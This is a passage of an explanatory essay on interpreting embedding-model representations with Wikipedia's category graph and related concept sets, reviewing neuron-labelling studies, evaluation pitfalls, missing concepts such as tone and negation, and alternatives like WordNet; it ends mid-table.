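Checking pairs of concepts for near-duplicates isn't enough to rule out redundant scores. The AG News list contains "Politics", "Sports" and "Politics and sports". The vector for "Politics and sports" may lie close to the average of the other two without being a near-duplicate of either, and the scores would then be nearly as redundant. Bhalla and colleagues check for a similar overlap in two-word phrases, removing any phrase whose vector has a cosine similarity above 0.9 with the average of the vectors for its separate words.

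In their experiment with restaurant reviews, Bidusa and Markovitch reduced the score for "Economy", but the Yelp list also contains "Trade" and "Industry". If the vectors for those concepts are close to the vector for "Economy", lowering the "Economy" score while holding the others fixed could move a review's representation in a direction that has little to do with money.

One fix is to damp the calculation by replacing *M*⁺ with *Mᵀ*(*MMᵀ* + *λI*)⁻¹, where *I* is the identity matrix and *λ* is a small positive number. With *λ* = 0.1, the edited vector in the example becomes a much less extreme (0.61, 0.58), approximately. But the layer then rebuilds the unedited text as about (0.94, 0.10) instead of (1, 0), so damping slightly alters every text, even those nobody wants to edit.

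Editing the vector directly would be simpler. Subtracting half of the first concept from (1, 0) leaves (0.5, 0). The two scores become 0.5 and 0.475, so the edit weakens the near-duplicate as well as the concept the user meant to change.

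## What have studies of image models with the same graph found?

Sarker and colleagues built their cycle-free version of the category graph to explain models that classify images, and their research group has used it for this since. Their studies are relevant to text because they use the same categories. The group also tests a label by collecting new examples of it, which Simhi and Markovitch didn't do for CES.

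Much of this work labels neurons. A neuron in a network computes one number, its activation, for each image. Researchers label the neuron by looking for something that the images with high activations share and the others lack.

### Concept induction and the coverage score

Concept induction automates that search. Given positive examples, negative examples and a hierarchy of classes, it looks for a description that fits all the positive examples and none of the negative ones. Exact methods check each candidate description by logical deduction, and a single run can take over two hours, according to *Explaining Deep Learning Hidden Neuron Activations using Concept Induction* (Dalal, Sarker and colleagues, 2023). The image studies therefore use a faster program, ECII, which computes each example's classes in advance and tries only a limited range of descriptions.

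Often no description is perfect, so ECII ranks the candidates. The usual measure is coverage:

```
coverage = (positives that fit + negatives that don't fit) / all examples
```

Suppose a neuron responds strongly to three invented images and not to three others. The program receives only the objects in each image:

| Image | Response | Objects |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Strong | dishwasher, table |
| 2 | Strong | refrigerator, window |
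| 3 | Strong | microwave, table |
| 4 | Weak | table, chair |
| 5 | Weak | bed, window |
| 6 | Weak | car, road |

"Table" fits two of the three positive images and one of the three negative ones, so its coverage is (2 + 2) / 6 = 0.67. "Dishwasher" fits one positive image and no negative ones, so its coverage is also (1 + 3) / 6 = 0.67. If the hierarchy places dishwashers, refrigerators and microwaves under "Appliances", that class has a coverage of 1, even though none of the images is tagged "appliance".

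Coverage is misleading when one set is much larger than the other. With 5 positive and 995 negative examples, a description that fits none of them scores 0.995.

### Wikipedia's categories against a hand-built ontology

Sarker and colleagues used coverage to compare their graph with SUMO, the hand-built ontology. They ran ECII on images from ADE20K, a collection in which the objects in each picture are tagged, to describe one kind of scene in contrast to others. ECII returned many rules for each task, and they averaged the rules' coverage. The last column below adds a baseline, which is the better of the scores for a rule that fits every image and a rule that fits none.

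| Scene to describe | Contrasted with | Positive images | Wikipedia | SUMO | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Markets | Workrooms, warehouses | 37 of 96 | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.61 |
| Mountains | Markets, workrooms | 85 of 181 | 0.61 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| Outdoor warehouses | Indoor warehouses | 3 of 55 | 0.94 | 0.89 | 0.95 |
| Warehouses | Workrooms | 55 of 59 | 0.56 | 0.24 | 0.93 |
| Workrooms | Warehouses | 4 of 59 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.93 |

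The two hierarchies tied on the first task, and Wikipedia did better on the other four. In the task with the widest gap, the average Wikipedia rule was correct for about 33 of the 59 images, and the average SUMO rule for about 14. Sarker and colleagues suggest that Wikipedia's greater breadth and depth helped it describe so many warehouses.

The result is less impressive because a rule that labeled every image a warehouse would have been right 55 times. In the two tasks with only three or four positive images, the average Wikipedia rule did no better than a rule that fits no images. These averages cover between 128 and 286 Wikipedia rules per task, many of them presumably poor, while a user would read only the first few. Comparing the best rules from each hierarchy would be more useful.

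### Labelling neurons and checking the labels

Dalal, Rayan and colleagues (2024), in *On the Value of Labeled Data and Symbolic Methods*, applied concept induction to a network that sorts images into ten kinds of scene, such as bathrooms and streets. They labelled the 64 neurons of a layer near the output in five steps:

1. Run 1,370 ADE20K images through the network and record each neuron's activations.
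2. For each neuron, take the images that reach at least 80% of its highest activation as positive examples, and those at 20% or below as negative ones.
3. Match the images' object tags to identically spelled names in a hierarchy of about two million classes, run ECII, and keep the label with the highest coverage.
4. Search Google Images for the label and run 80% of the pictures found through the network. If at least 80% of these activate the neuron, the label counts as confirmed.
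5. Use the remaining pictures for a statistical test.

ECII returned the label "cross_walk" for one neuron. Of 186 new pictures of crosswalks, 165 (89%) activated the neuron, compared with 29% of the pictures found with other labels. Fourteen of the 64 neurons did not respond to any image, and 20 of the other 50 had a confirmed label.

The statistical test was the Mann–Whitney U test, which ranks the activations for all the pictures together and checks whether those for the label's pictures tend to rank higher. Of the 20 confirmed labels, 19 passed. The exception was "building", whose neuron responded to 81% of pictures of buildings and 73% of other pictures.

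The new pictures were essential because coverage had not separated good labels from bad ones. Every label scored above 0.96, including "Paper_towels, jar", which scored 0.999 even though none of its 87 new pictures activated the neuron. The scores were probably all high because the two sets were imbalanced, since few images come close to a neuron's highest activation.

It's less clear what the two million classes contributed. The labels look like ADE20K's object tags ("night_table", "soap_dish") rather than Wikipedia's plural category names. In the first version of the study, ECII's top 50 descriptions for one neuron reduced to 15 words, all for things like "floor", "flooring", "window" and "windowpane". Running ECII on the tags without the hierarchy would show whether the categories improved the labels.

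#### How strong is an activation?

An earlier version of the paper, *Understanding CNN Hidden Neuron Activations Using Structured Background Knowledge and Deductive Reasoning* (Dalal, Sarker and colleagues, 2023), states that a new picture activates a neuron if it produces at least 80% of the neuron's highest activation, which is 8.72 out of 10.90 for the crosswalk neuron. It reports that 43 of 47 crosswalk pictures reached this level in the final test, but gives their median activation as 4.13. These figures conflict, because the median would be at least 8.72 if 43 of the 47 pictures had reached that level.

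The published numbers fit a different rule, under which any activation above zero counts. For all 20 confirmed neurons, the median activation for other labels' pictures is above zero exactly when more than half of those pictures count as activating the neuron. If that was the rule, a confirmed label means that most pictures of the thing activate the neuron at least slightly, which is a much weaker claim than that they activate it strongly. The rule doesn't affect the statistical test, which doesn't depend on the threshold.

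#### Responses to other things

The confirmation step also doesn't take into account how often a neuron responds to pictures of other things, so a neuron that responds to nearly everything will pass for nearly any label. The neuron labeled "central_reservation", the strip between the two sides of a highway, responded to 96% of the pictures for that label and 85% of the other pictures.

Dalal, Rayan and Hitzler (2024), in *Error-margin Analysis for Hidden Neuron Activation Labels*, propose telling users how likely it is that an image really matches the label when the neuron activates. This also depends on how common the thing is. If one image in ten contains a crosswalk, the probability for the crosswalk neuron is

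```
(0.1 × 0.887) / (0.1 × 0.887 + 0.9 × 0.289) = 0.25
```

So only a quarter of the images that activate it would contain a crosswalk. For "central_reservation", the same calculation gives 0.11, hardly more than the 0.1 we started with.

Web image searches also introduce errors. In the first version of the study, a search for "edifice" returned pictures of a wristwatch with that name, and "base" returned both bed frames and military bases. A subtler problem is that pictures of soap dishes often show bathrooms, so the neuron labelled "flusher, soap_dish" may respond to bathrooms in general. Testing this would require pictures of soap dishes outside bathrooms and of bathrooms without soap dishes.

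### Comparison with other ways of labelling

Dalal and colleagues applied the same confirmation and testing to two other methods. CLIP-Dissect uses CLIP, the model for images and captions, to choose each neuron's label from 20,000 common English words. The other method gives the language model GPT-4 the object tags of positive and negative images and asks it how the positive images differ.

| Method | Neurons with a confirmed label | Neurons that also passed the test | Different labels among these |
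|---|---|---|---|
| Concept induction | 20 | 19 | 18 |
| GPT-4 | 27 | 25 | 14 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 8 | 8 | 5 |

The last column is a recount of the published results. The paper's count of 19 labels for concept induction includes "skyscraper" twice, and its count of 12 for GPT-4 leaves out two labels that failed on one neuron but passed on others.

Dalal and colleagues prefer concept induction because it finds a larger number of different labels. But GPT-4 explained more neurons, and many of its labels were scenes, such as "Bathroom" and "Kitchen". The network's task was to recognise scenes, so "Bathroom" may describe a neuron more accurately than "shower_stall, cistern". Concept induction couldn't easily produce that label, since the researchers deliberately linked images to the hierarchy only through the objects in them.

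A confirmed label may not describe what a neuron detects. Concept induction labelled one neuron "slope", CLIP-Dissect labelled it "dining" and GPT-4 labelled it "Outdoor Scenery". All three labels passed both the confirmation step and the statistical test. But the neuron responded to about 70% of the pictures for other labels, so it was probably detecting something none of the three labels describes.

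In a second evaluation, the researchers trained classifiers to recognise each concept from all 64 activations. Average accuracy was almost the same for concept induction (91.5%) and CLIP-Dissect (91.6%), and lower for GPT-4 (87.6%). They also report 96% for the best 22 of concept induction's 69 concepts, to match the 22 from CLIP-Dissect, but selecting the best concepts this way would raise any method's average.

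### A second network

Sen Sarma, Akkamahadevi and Hitzler (2026), in *A Case Study on Concept Induction for Neuron-Level Interpretability in CNN*, repeated the procedure with a different network and a different image collection, SUN2012. They confirmed labels for 32 of 64 neurons, and 29 of these passed the statistical test. They compare the 32 neurons with 19 in the earlier study, but 19 was the number of different labels in that study. The later study confirmed labels for 32 neurons, compared with 20 in the earlier one, and these included 24 different labels, compared with 19.

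Six neurons had the label "snowy_mountain", which is also one of the ten scenes the network had learned to recognise. The neurons again often responded to other pictures, with rates ranging from 23% for "crosswalk" to 78% for "fence". A fairly selective crosswalk neuron turned up in both networks, which is encouraging. However, the same research group did both studies with the same method, so the second study doesn't rule out problems with the method.

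### Do people find the descriptions accurate?

In *Towards Human-Compatible XAI*, Widmer, Sarker and colleagues (2022) asked people to judge lists of up to seven concepts from the category graph. Each question showed two groups of eight images, such as bakeries and apartment buildings, and two lists. Participants chose the list that better described what the first group had and the second didn't. The lists for the 45 pairs of groups were written by people, produced by ECII, or "semi-random".

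For the semi-random lists, the researchers shuffled the images between the two groups before running ECII, so the lists named things that were in the images but didn't distinguish the groups. These lists are a much better control than random words, which anyone could easily reject.

The 296 participants in the analysis preferred ECII's lists to the semi-random ones 87% of the time, and the human lists to ECII's 87% of the time. ECII's list beat the human one for poolrooms and driveways but lost to the semi-random list for four pairs, including valleys and yards.

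Barua, Widmer and Hitzler (2024), in *Concept Induction using LLMs*, reused the 45 pairs and found that people preferred GPT-4's lists to ECII's 63% of the time. For the bakeries, ECII's list contained only things visible in the pictures ("Basket, Bread, Cake, Ceiling, Floor, Person, Wall"), while GPT-4's list began with "Bakery Shop".

The first experiment didn't involve a model, so these preferences aren't evidence about one. The second experiment by Widmer and colleagues used a real classifier, which recognised scenes from object tags. ECII generated lists describing how the classifier's mistakes differed from its correct answers, and 100 participants had to match each list to the right group of images. They did clearly better than chance with ECII's lists, and better still with lists written by people.

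Before this experiment, the researchers removed abstract concepts from ECII's lists because people's own descriptions were noticeably more concrete. People might do worse with unfiltered category names. The classifier was also unusually easy to explain because it based its decisions on the same kind of tags that ECII used.

Other work on labelling neurons also relies on human judgements. *Beyond Top Activations* (2025) notes that researchers often use crowd-sourced ratings to evaluate neuron descriptions but have paid little attention to how they design the rating studies.

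### Testing category names on new texts

The confirmation step would work for CES with few changes. To test "Viral marketing", one could collect 100 articles about viral marketing and 100 about viruses, run them through the model, and compare their scores for the category. If the articles about viruses scored as high, the name would be a poor label for what the score measures. The test needs the articles about viruses because marketing articles alone could confirm the label even if it were a poor one, just as pictures of central reservations did for a neuron that responds to almost everything.

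Unlike the comparisons between classifiers, this test should fail if someone swaps the names "Viral marketing" and "Operas", because the names determine which articles the researchers collect.

Concept induction is harder to transfer to text. An image with the tag "door" matches a class called "door", and the tag is correct if there is a door in the picture. Sentences don't come with a list of objects. A program could find "flu" and "schools" in "Flu is spreading through the schools", but it would find the same two in "Flu has disappeared from the schools". If a model represents these sentences differently, no description built from the two tags can capture the difference.

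Widmer and colleagues matched their object tags to Wikipedia articles and then looked up the articles' categories. A program could do the same with the words of a sentence, but it would have to pick the right article for words with several meanings, such as "bias" and "virus". Wrong links in the category graph would also matter more than they do for CES.

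## Which concepts does the category graph lack?

Wikipedia's editors use categories to sort articles by subject, so the categories can name what a text is about, such as flu and schools. But a text also has other properties, such as being angry, formal, short or untrue. A model's vector may reflect some of these properties even though no category names them.

### A text about anger and an angry text

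Wikipedia has a category called "Anger". It contains articles about anger, which are themselves calm, so the category doesn't collect angry texts. Three short sentences show the difference:

| Sentence | About anger? | Angry? |
|---|---|---|
| Anger raises the heart rate. | Yes | No |
| You've lost my luggage again! | No | Yes |
| I'm furious with you! | Yes | Yes |

If the score for "Anger" depends on the subject, the first and third sentences should score high, and if it depends on tone, the second and third should. The third should score high either way, so a test to distinguish the two needs the first and second sentences. Simhi and Markovitch don't report such a test.

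The score could also depend on both subject and tone. Suppose the first dimension of a toy model represents anger as a subject, the second an angry tone, and the third luggage. The name "Anger" has the vector (0.8, 0.6, 0). The sentence about heart rate, (1, 0, 0), scores 0.8, and the complaint about luggage, (0, 0.8, 0.6), scores 0.48. A category with the vector (0, 0, 1), such as "Luggage", would score 0.6 for the complaint and rank above "Anger". Even if a reader noticed "Anger" in second place, the name wouldn't show whether the text was angry or only about anger.

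The same doubt applies to labels for the features that sparse autoencoders find in language models. *Sparse Autoencoders Map Brain-LLM Alignment onto Cortical Semantic Topography* (2026) describes a GPT-2 XL feature that people judged to represent emotional states. The words that activate it most include "sad", "joy", "dread" and "furious", which name emotions. The complaint about luggage contains none of these words.

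### Properties that have no category

**Tone.** Simhi and Markovitch left out sentiment analysis because their categories lacked the concepts for it. Wikipedia's categories also lack concepts for formality. The "Slang" category, for example, contains articles about slang, but they are written in formal prose. *A Universal Vibe?* (2026) compares how often a model's features are active for slang and for literal uses. One feature was active for 59.9% of the English slang examples and 7.8% of the literal ones, and it was also among the 100 most useful features in the study's two other languages. So the model seems to represent informality to some extent, not just particular English words.

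**Grammar and length.** Another of the GPT-2 XL features is active on relative pronouns such as "who" and "which", and another on word endings such as "-ment" and "-ness". *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models* (2026) examines the features active on the word "growing" in one sentence. The top two reflect the "-ing" form of "grow", and a third seems to respond to verbs that take a body part as an argument. A category of texts containing such verbs would be of little use in an encyclopedia.

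The length of a text can affect its representation. *Linguistic Features of Local Geometry in Language Models* (2026) tries to predict a property of the space around each vector, roughly the number of independent directions in which its neighbours spread out. In the early layers of all three models, the most useful predictor was the number of tokens in the text. The share of nouns and the amount of punctuation also helped. These results concern the space around a vector and not the information in it, but they suggest that two texts on the same subject may have vectors whose neighbours are arranged quite differently.

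**Negation and relations.** "The vaccine works" and "The vaccine doesn't work" could easily have the same top five categories, as could "Google sued Microsoft" and "Microsoft sued Google". Comparing the two sentences' vectors directly can help show why. If their cosine similarity is 0.99, the model itself hardly distinguishes them. If it is 0.7 and the top five categories are still the same, the model represents a difference that the categories don't capture. The first explanation is a serious possibility because Rizwan and colleagues found that even recent embedding models often failed when a distractor changed who did what to whom.

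The category graph lacks concepts for what the speaker is doing, such as asking a question, refusing or lying. Texts that do these different things can have the same subject. Deception is the hardest to detect. An embedding model gives "I posted the cheque on Monday" the same vector whether the sentence is honest or a lie, because the words are the same, so no set of concepts could separate the two cases. If a model writes the sentence itself, however, its internal activity might reflect an aim to mislead.

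*Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) suggests that some features may correspond to whole propositions, or to attitudes such as goals, rather than to concepts. "Vaccines are safe" is a proposition that someone can believe, doubt or hope for. The category "Vaccines" gives only the subject of that proposition.

**Combinations.** A good list of categories for both "a doctor who is afraid of dogs" and "a dog that is afraid of doctors" might be "Physicians", "Dogs" and "Fear". The list has no grammar, so a reader can't tell who is afraid of whom.

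Wikipedia does have categories for some combinations, such as "German inventors", but they multiply quickly. Covering 50 professions in 200 countries takes 10,000 combined categories, while 250 separate ones would let readers combine them as needed. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) give a mathematical reason to prefer separate concepts. They imagine a person with a tiny vocabulary who sees a tree beside a sidewalk every day and invents the word "sidewalktree". To describe a tree without a sidewalk, the person needs a second word meaning "no sidewalk", so the invention saves nothing. They prove that, under certain assumptions, any smaller vocabulary that still describes every input exactly must use at least twice as many words for some inputs. Separate words still don't show how the things they name are related.

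### How a list of topics can carry sentiment

Categories seem able to handle sentiment in Bidusa and Markovitch's experiment with Yelp reviews. A model's vectors had to pass through 100 categories, none of which names praise or complaint. New classifiers trained on the altered models' output still identified favourable reviews with 90.44% to 91.11% accuracy, compared with 90.78% for the original model.

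Two of the four versions reached 90.44% and 90.54% even though Bidusa and Markovitch chose the categories using general text rather than restaurant reviews and retrained the model's later layers only on Wikipedia articles.

Part of the explanation may be that subjects and opinions go together. If complaints mention prices more often than praise does, a score for "Economy" helps to separate them. But scores can also carry sentiment when the subject is exactly the same. In another toy example, the first dimension represents food and the second represents approval. A favourable review has the vector (0.8, 0.6) and an unfavourable one (0.8, −0.6). Two categories from the Yelp list have nearly the same vectors, (0.96, 0.28) for "Cuisine" and (0.96, −0.28) for "Dairy dishes":

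| Review | "Cuisine" | "Dairy dishes" | First minus second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable | 0.94 | 0.60 | +0.34 |
| Unfavourable | 0.60 | 0.94 | −0.34 |

A classifier can separate the reviews perfectly by subtracting one score from the other. But a person who sees that the model places one review closer to cuisine and the other closer to dairy dishes might reasonably conclude that the second customer complained about the cheese.

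An explanation's top categories may therefore describe a review's subject correctly but omit the reason for its classification. The model may also use a property that no category names. Bidusa and Markovitch suggest that companies could use their method to reduce the influence of politics on software that filters job applications, by lowering the scores for political categories. The Yelp result is a reason for caution because an applicant's politics might also affect the scores for "Religion", "Geography" and "The arts", in which case someone who checked only the political scores would wrongly conclude that the problem was solved.

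It also shows that Simhi and Markovitch's reason for avoiding sentiment applies to people more than to classifiers. Their classifiers would probably have done well on Yelp. The three students who classified texts from the names of three categories probably would not have, because "Pubs", "Cuisine" and "Nightlife" fit good and bad reviews equally well. Repeating the student test with reviews would measure this difference. Accuracy near 50% would mean that the names convey almost none of the sentiment information in the scores.

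### How many of a model's features would have a category?

Sparse autoencoders can give a rough estimate of how much the categories miss, because they learn features from the model's activations rather than from a list of names. No published study seems to have counted how many of these features match an encyclopedia's concepts, though some recent work comes close.

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Token Scale*, sampled 1,000 features at random from each of several autoencoders trained on the language model Qwen3.5-9B-Base and examined ten passages that strongly activated each feature. A feature passed if at least six of the passages shared a stable meaning or function that a surface rule, such as a fixed phrase or a pattern of punctuation, couldn't explain. In total, 17.2% of the features passed in an autoencoder trained on individual tokens, compared with 34.8% in one trained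 on averages over longer passages. The second figure is more relevant to CES, which also uses one vector for a whole text.

Neither figure measures the share of features that have a Wikipedia category. For example, a feature for abandoning one line of reasoning and trying another could pass even if Wikipedia has no category for it.

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg started from known categories and looked for features that match them. They trained autoencoders with up to 131,072 features on two recent embedding models. Their categories were places grouped by country and continent, and species grouped by biological classification. For each group, they chose the feature that best picked out its members, then tested it on held-out examples. On average, the matches were best in autoencoders with 65,536 or 131,072 features.

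They also searched the largest autoencoder for pairs in which one feature seemed to be a broader version of the other, and found 114,762. One chain runs from "Food" to "Potatoes" to "Hash browns / rosti", and another from "Music" to "Jazz" to "John Coltrane". Wikipedia's editors might well have produced the same chains. But the autoencoders also had features for prefixes, such as "a" and the narrower "ab" and "as", which are no use for sorting articles by subject.

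In an ordinary text, features with no clear subject can outnumber the rest. In *Domain-Filtered Knowledge Graphs from Sparse Autoencoder Features*, Winnicki, Gnanasekaran and Darve (2026) wanted to map the concepts a model uses when it processes a biology textbook. They had to filter the features first, because many of the active ones tracked punctuation, formatting, the flow of the discussion or vague language about quantities. Comparing activity on the biology book with activity on history and geology textbooks helped them remove features common to any textbook.

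In *Sparse Autoencoders Are a Shared Coordinate System for Symbolic Matching*, Yang, Meng and colleagues (2026) found a similar mixture when they matched terms between databases. For the class "trainstation" in one database, two features for railroads and stations accounted for 93% of its similarity to "RailwayStation" in another. That result depended on giving rare features more weight. With equal weights, the features did worse than the model's ordinary vectors in 15 of 18 comparisons, probably because features that are active on almost everything outweighed the few that identify the subject.

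For a direct count, researchers could take a random sample of features and find the category whose articles activate each one most selectively. With 2.6 million categories, some would match a feature by chance, so the researchers would need to check each match on articles they hadn't used to find it. They could then report the share of features with a good match and examine the rest to see what kinds of concept are missing.

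The features aren't a complete inventory of concepts either. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), a study of the language model Claude 3 Sonnet, compared autoencoders with 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. The two larger ones had a group of earthquake features near the features for San Francisco, but the smallest had nothing similar there. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (Liu and Deng, 2026) also questions whether every feature has a meaning, since some may exist because of how the autoencoder was trained. So a feature without a matching category doesn't always mean that the graph lacks a concept.

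### Concepts for which people have no words

All the gaps so far involve things that people can describe, even if Wikipedia has no category for them. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, argue that there is a deeper gap between human concepts and machine concepts. They start from the premise that machines and people divide up the world differently, so machines have some concepts that people lack. They expect that even concepts the two seem to share, such as sentiment, will turn out to differ when examined carefully. They conclude that people need to invent words for machine concepts.

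Their best evidence comes from board games. In 2016 the program AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in a game that included a move few strong players would have considered, and people still don't know the general idea behind it. Researchers later found unfamiliar concepts in AlphaZero, a related program that plays chess, and taught them to four top grandmasters. A language model's list of nearest categories could not have included such concepts, because no one had named them.

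Hewitt and colleagues also think that a new word guards against wishful thinking. OpenAI found a single unit in a network whose activity matched the sentiment of film reviews fairly well, and called it the "sentiment neuron". With a new name, they argue, people would have been less likely to assume that it meant what they mean by sentiment. The same could be said of every concept vector in CES. The direction for the text "Economy" comes from the model, and its name may lead us to assume too much about it. *VASAE* (2026) names features after the closest word or part of a word in a model's vocabulary, but treats these names only as labels for directions. It adds that a feature can be readable without affecting what the model does.

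Hewitt and colleagues discuss the objection that people already have enough words, and that a longer description can express whatever a single word doesn't. They largely accept this, but reply that long descriptions are clumsy. Without the word "house", for example, we couldn't easily form "houseboat" or "courthouse". This means that people can understand AI with their existing vocabulary, only less conveniently, which is a more modest claim than the paper's title suggests. *Position* (2025), a paper on using sparse autoencoders to discover unknown concepts, takes something close to the opposing view and in practice defines concepts by descriptions in ordinary language.

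Descriptions would help CES only if someone wrote them. Category names are short, so the method's vocabulary is much narrower than that of English. One could add a description like "a customer who is polite but will not come back" to the concept set without inventing any words.

Another objection is that the gap between people and machines will close as models improve. Hewitt and colleagues reply that models still react strangely to tiny changes in a prompt, and that machines with superhuman abilities will have more concepts that people lack. That seems right for AlphaZero, which learned by playing against itself. It's less clear for a model that represents sentences, because it learns from human writing and so may divide up the world much as writers do.

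Strange features are also weaker evidence of strange concepts than they seem. One feature in Peng, Kleinberg and Garg's autoencoder with 4,096 features responded to mathematical transforms, electrical transformers, Kafka's *The Metamorphosis* and the robots in *Transformers*. No ordinary category covers all of these. But in the autoencoder with 131,072 features, the robots and the electrical devices had separate, easily named features. The odd mixture therefore came at least partly from having too few features, not from an unfamiliar concept in the embedding model.

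### Subjects that editors cover unevenly

Wikipedia's categories reflect what its editors choose to write about and what its rules allow. Under the notability rule, a subject generally needs significant coverage in reliable, independent sources before it can have an article. In May 2018, a volunteer reviewer rejected a draft article about the physicist Donna Strickland, who won a Nobel Prize that October, because the draft didn't show enough such coverage.

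The rule suits an encyclopedia, but it also affects the category graph, because editors don't normally keep categories without articles to put in them. The graph therefore barely covers activities that few publications discuss, such as asking a neighbour to feed a cat. This is a problem for explaining how a model represents emails or customer complaints, which are mostly about such things. Subjects that attract keen editors, however, can have very detailed categories. The lists Bidusa and Markovitch printed include "Gaelic games by century", "Turkish ministerial offices" and "Entertainment in Chennai".

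The available concepts also depend on the language edition. The Cebuano edition, in a language of the Philippines, is one of the largest by number of articles, mainly because a computer program wrote millions of short articles about species and places. A category's size in that edition is therefore a poor measure of what Cebuano speakers find important. Editions also divide the same subject differently. English Wikipedia has categories such as "American women novelists", while German editors generally tag people as women or men separately from their professions.

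The English approach caused a public dispute in April 2013. The novelist Amanda Filipacchi wrote in the *New York Times* that editors were moving women out of "American novelists" and into "American women novelists", leaving mostly men in the general category. Wikipedia's rules for such categories require editors to keep women in the general category as well, and editors began to put them back after the article appeared.

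CES normally uses only category names, so moving the articles wouldn't have changed any scores. But if someone had built the concept vector for "American novelists" by averaging the category's articles, the average would have come almost entirely from articles about men.

However, which categories exist can affect CES. If the concept set contains "American novelists" and "American women novelists" but not "American men novelists", a text about Toni Morrison might match both categories, while one about Philip Roth matches only the first. The explanations would then mention sex only for the woman, which a reader could easily mistake for a bias in the model. Adding the men's category would be a quick check. If it ranked as high for Roth as the women's category did for Morrison, the imbalance came from the concept set.

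#### Old copies of the graph

A fixed copy of the graph also goes out of date. Simhi and Markovitch used a copy from 2020. It included the COVID-19 pandemic, but by the time their paper was published, it lacked Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 and the chatbot ChatGPT. For a text about ChatGPT, CES with this graph might list "Artificial intelligence" and "Machine learning" even if the model under study had a detailed representation of chatbots.

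The graph's age matters much more for some subjects than for others. Categories for fossils or operas probably need few changes each year, while those for politics and technology need many. A reader who sees only a general category can't tell whether the model encodes nothing more specific or the graph is too old. One can fill a small gap without rebuilding the graph, because CES can rank any text. For example, one can add "ChatGPT" to the concept set by hand and check whether it ranks first.

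### Measuring what the concepts leave out

One can also look for gaps without knowing in advance what is missing. A Concept Layer rebuilds a text's vector *v* as *v*′, the closest match that its concepts allow. The remainder is the share of *v*'s squared length that *v*′ leaves out:

```
remainder = |v − v′|² / |v|²
```

A remainder of 0 means that the concepts can rebuild the vector exactly, and 1 means that they contribute nothing to it.

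In the three-dimensional example, suppose the concept set contains only "Infectious diseases" (0.8, 0.6, 0) and "Schools" (0, 0.6, 0.8). The flu sentence (0.6, 0.8, 0) has a remainder of about 0.06, and a text about a volcano (0, 0, 1) has a remainder of about 0.26. To find a real gap, one would compute the remainder for thousands of texts and read those with the largest. If most of them were questions, or were about volcanoes, that would suggest which concepts to add.

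A small remainder can be misleading if all of a model's vectors point in roughly the same direction. In GPT-2, the vectors of random sentences have a cosine of 0.996 with one another. If the vectors for category names are equally close to those of sentences, a single category such as "Volcanoes" would leave a remainder of only about 0.008 (1 − 0.996²) for almost any text. Subtracting the average text vector from every text and concept vector before computing the remainder avoids most of this problem.

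A small remainder also doesn't mean that the names describe the text. Adding "Volcanoes", (0, 0, 1), to the two concepts in the example reduces the flu sentence's remainder from 0.06 to 0, although the sentence has nothing to do with volcanoes. This happens because "Volcanoes" gets a negative weight. Bhalla and colleagues' method allows only positive weights, which would keep the remainder at 0.06, so it is better for finding gaps. If negative weights are allowed, the usual set of 768 categories would leave no remainder for any text, as long as the concept vectors are linearly independent.

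Comparing a concept set with random directions helps to show how useful its concepts are. If the text vectors spread evenly over 384 dimensions, 100 random directions would leave an average remainder of (384 − 100) / 384, or 0.74. Real vectors are less evenly spread, so one should calculate the random figure from the same texts. If the categories leave a much smaller remainder than the random directions do, they must point towards something in those texts, but this doesn't show that their names describe it. The Yelp categories, for example, retained sentiment without naming it, and a low remainder would not have revealed that gap.

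A method can explain most of the variation between text vectors with only a few positive features for each text and still have poor names for its features. In *Aligning Sentence Embeddings to Human Concepts via Sparse Autoencoders*, Shin and Kim (2026) trained an autoencoder on vectors for 3.8 million sentences from Wikipedia. It used at most 32 of its 12,288 features for each sentence and explained 92.6% of the variation between the vectors. Many of the features are easy to name, such as one for the punk band the Ramones. Another is active for a Dutch football club, a British warship and a hero of the Trojan War, which have little in common except the name Ajax.

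## When is another source of concepts better?

CES needs only a short text for each concept, so the names can come from anywhere, and replacing Wikipedia's categories with another list takes little programming. Whether the replacement helps depends on which fault of the categories matters most for the texts at hand: ambiguous names, unreliable links, an old copy of the graph, or the lack of any concept for tone or intention. Some alternatives also lose the category graph's advantage of not being derived from the model under study.

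### WordNet, Wikidata and the Microsoft Concept Graph

WordNet sorts English words by meaning. Each entry is a set of synonyms with a definition, and a word with several meanings has several entries, so the virus that causes flu is separate from the computer virus. The synonyms can make concept vectors less dependent on a single name, whereas a Wikipedia category has only one. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (Xiong, 2026) represents each WordNet entry by the average of the vectors for its synonyms, so the vector for "German shepherd" also reflects "German police dog" and "alsatian".

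WordNet's is-a links are also more reliable than Wikipedia's category links, because specialists wrote them by hand. But WordNet mostly covers general vocabulary, with few events or organizations, and the widely used Princeton version predates the COVID-19 pandemic. Its top levels contain entries like "abstraction" and "entity", which are too general to distinguish most texts from each other. An is-a hierarchy also separates related things. WordNet puts hospitals under buildings and institutions, and diseases under states of health, whereas Wikipedia puts both somewhere below "Health".

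Wikidata has much of Wikipedia's breadth, and many of its classes have a short description that could replace the bare name. Its raw hierarchy contains many errors, so a cleaned version such as WiCleanData is a better starting point. Its classes are kinds of thing, so they suit a text about a film or a city better than one about housing policy.

The Microsoft Concept Graph has 5.38 million concepts, about twice as many as English Wikipedia has categories. It also has 12.5 million instances and 85.1 million is-a relations, according to Schwarzenberg, Raithel and Harbecke (2019), in *Neural Vector Conceptualization for Word Vector Space Interpretation*. Each relation between an instance *i* and a concept *c* can be given a score for how representative they are of each other:

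```
rep(i, c) = P(c | i) × P(i | c)
```

*P*(*c* | *i*) is the probability of the concept given the instance, and *P*(*i* | *c*) is the probability of the instance given the concept. With invented numbers for "wood frog", the scores are:

| Concept | P(concept given wood frog) | P(wood frog given concept) | rep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animal | 0.30 | 0.0001 | 0.00003 |
| Frog | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.06 |
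| Freeze-tolerant frog | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.025 |

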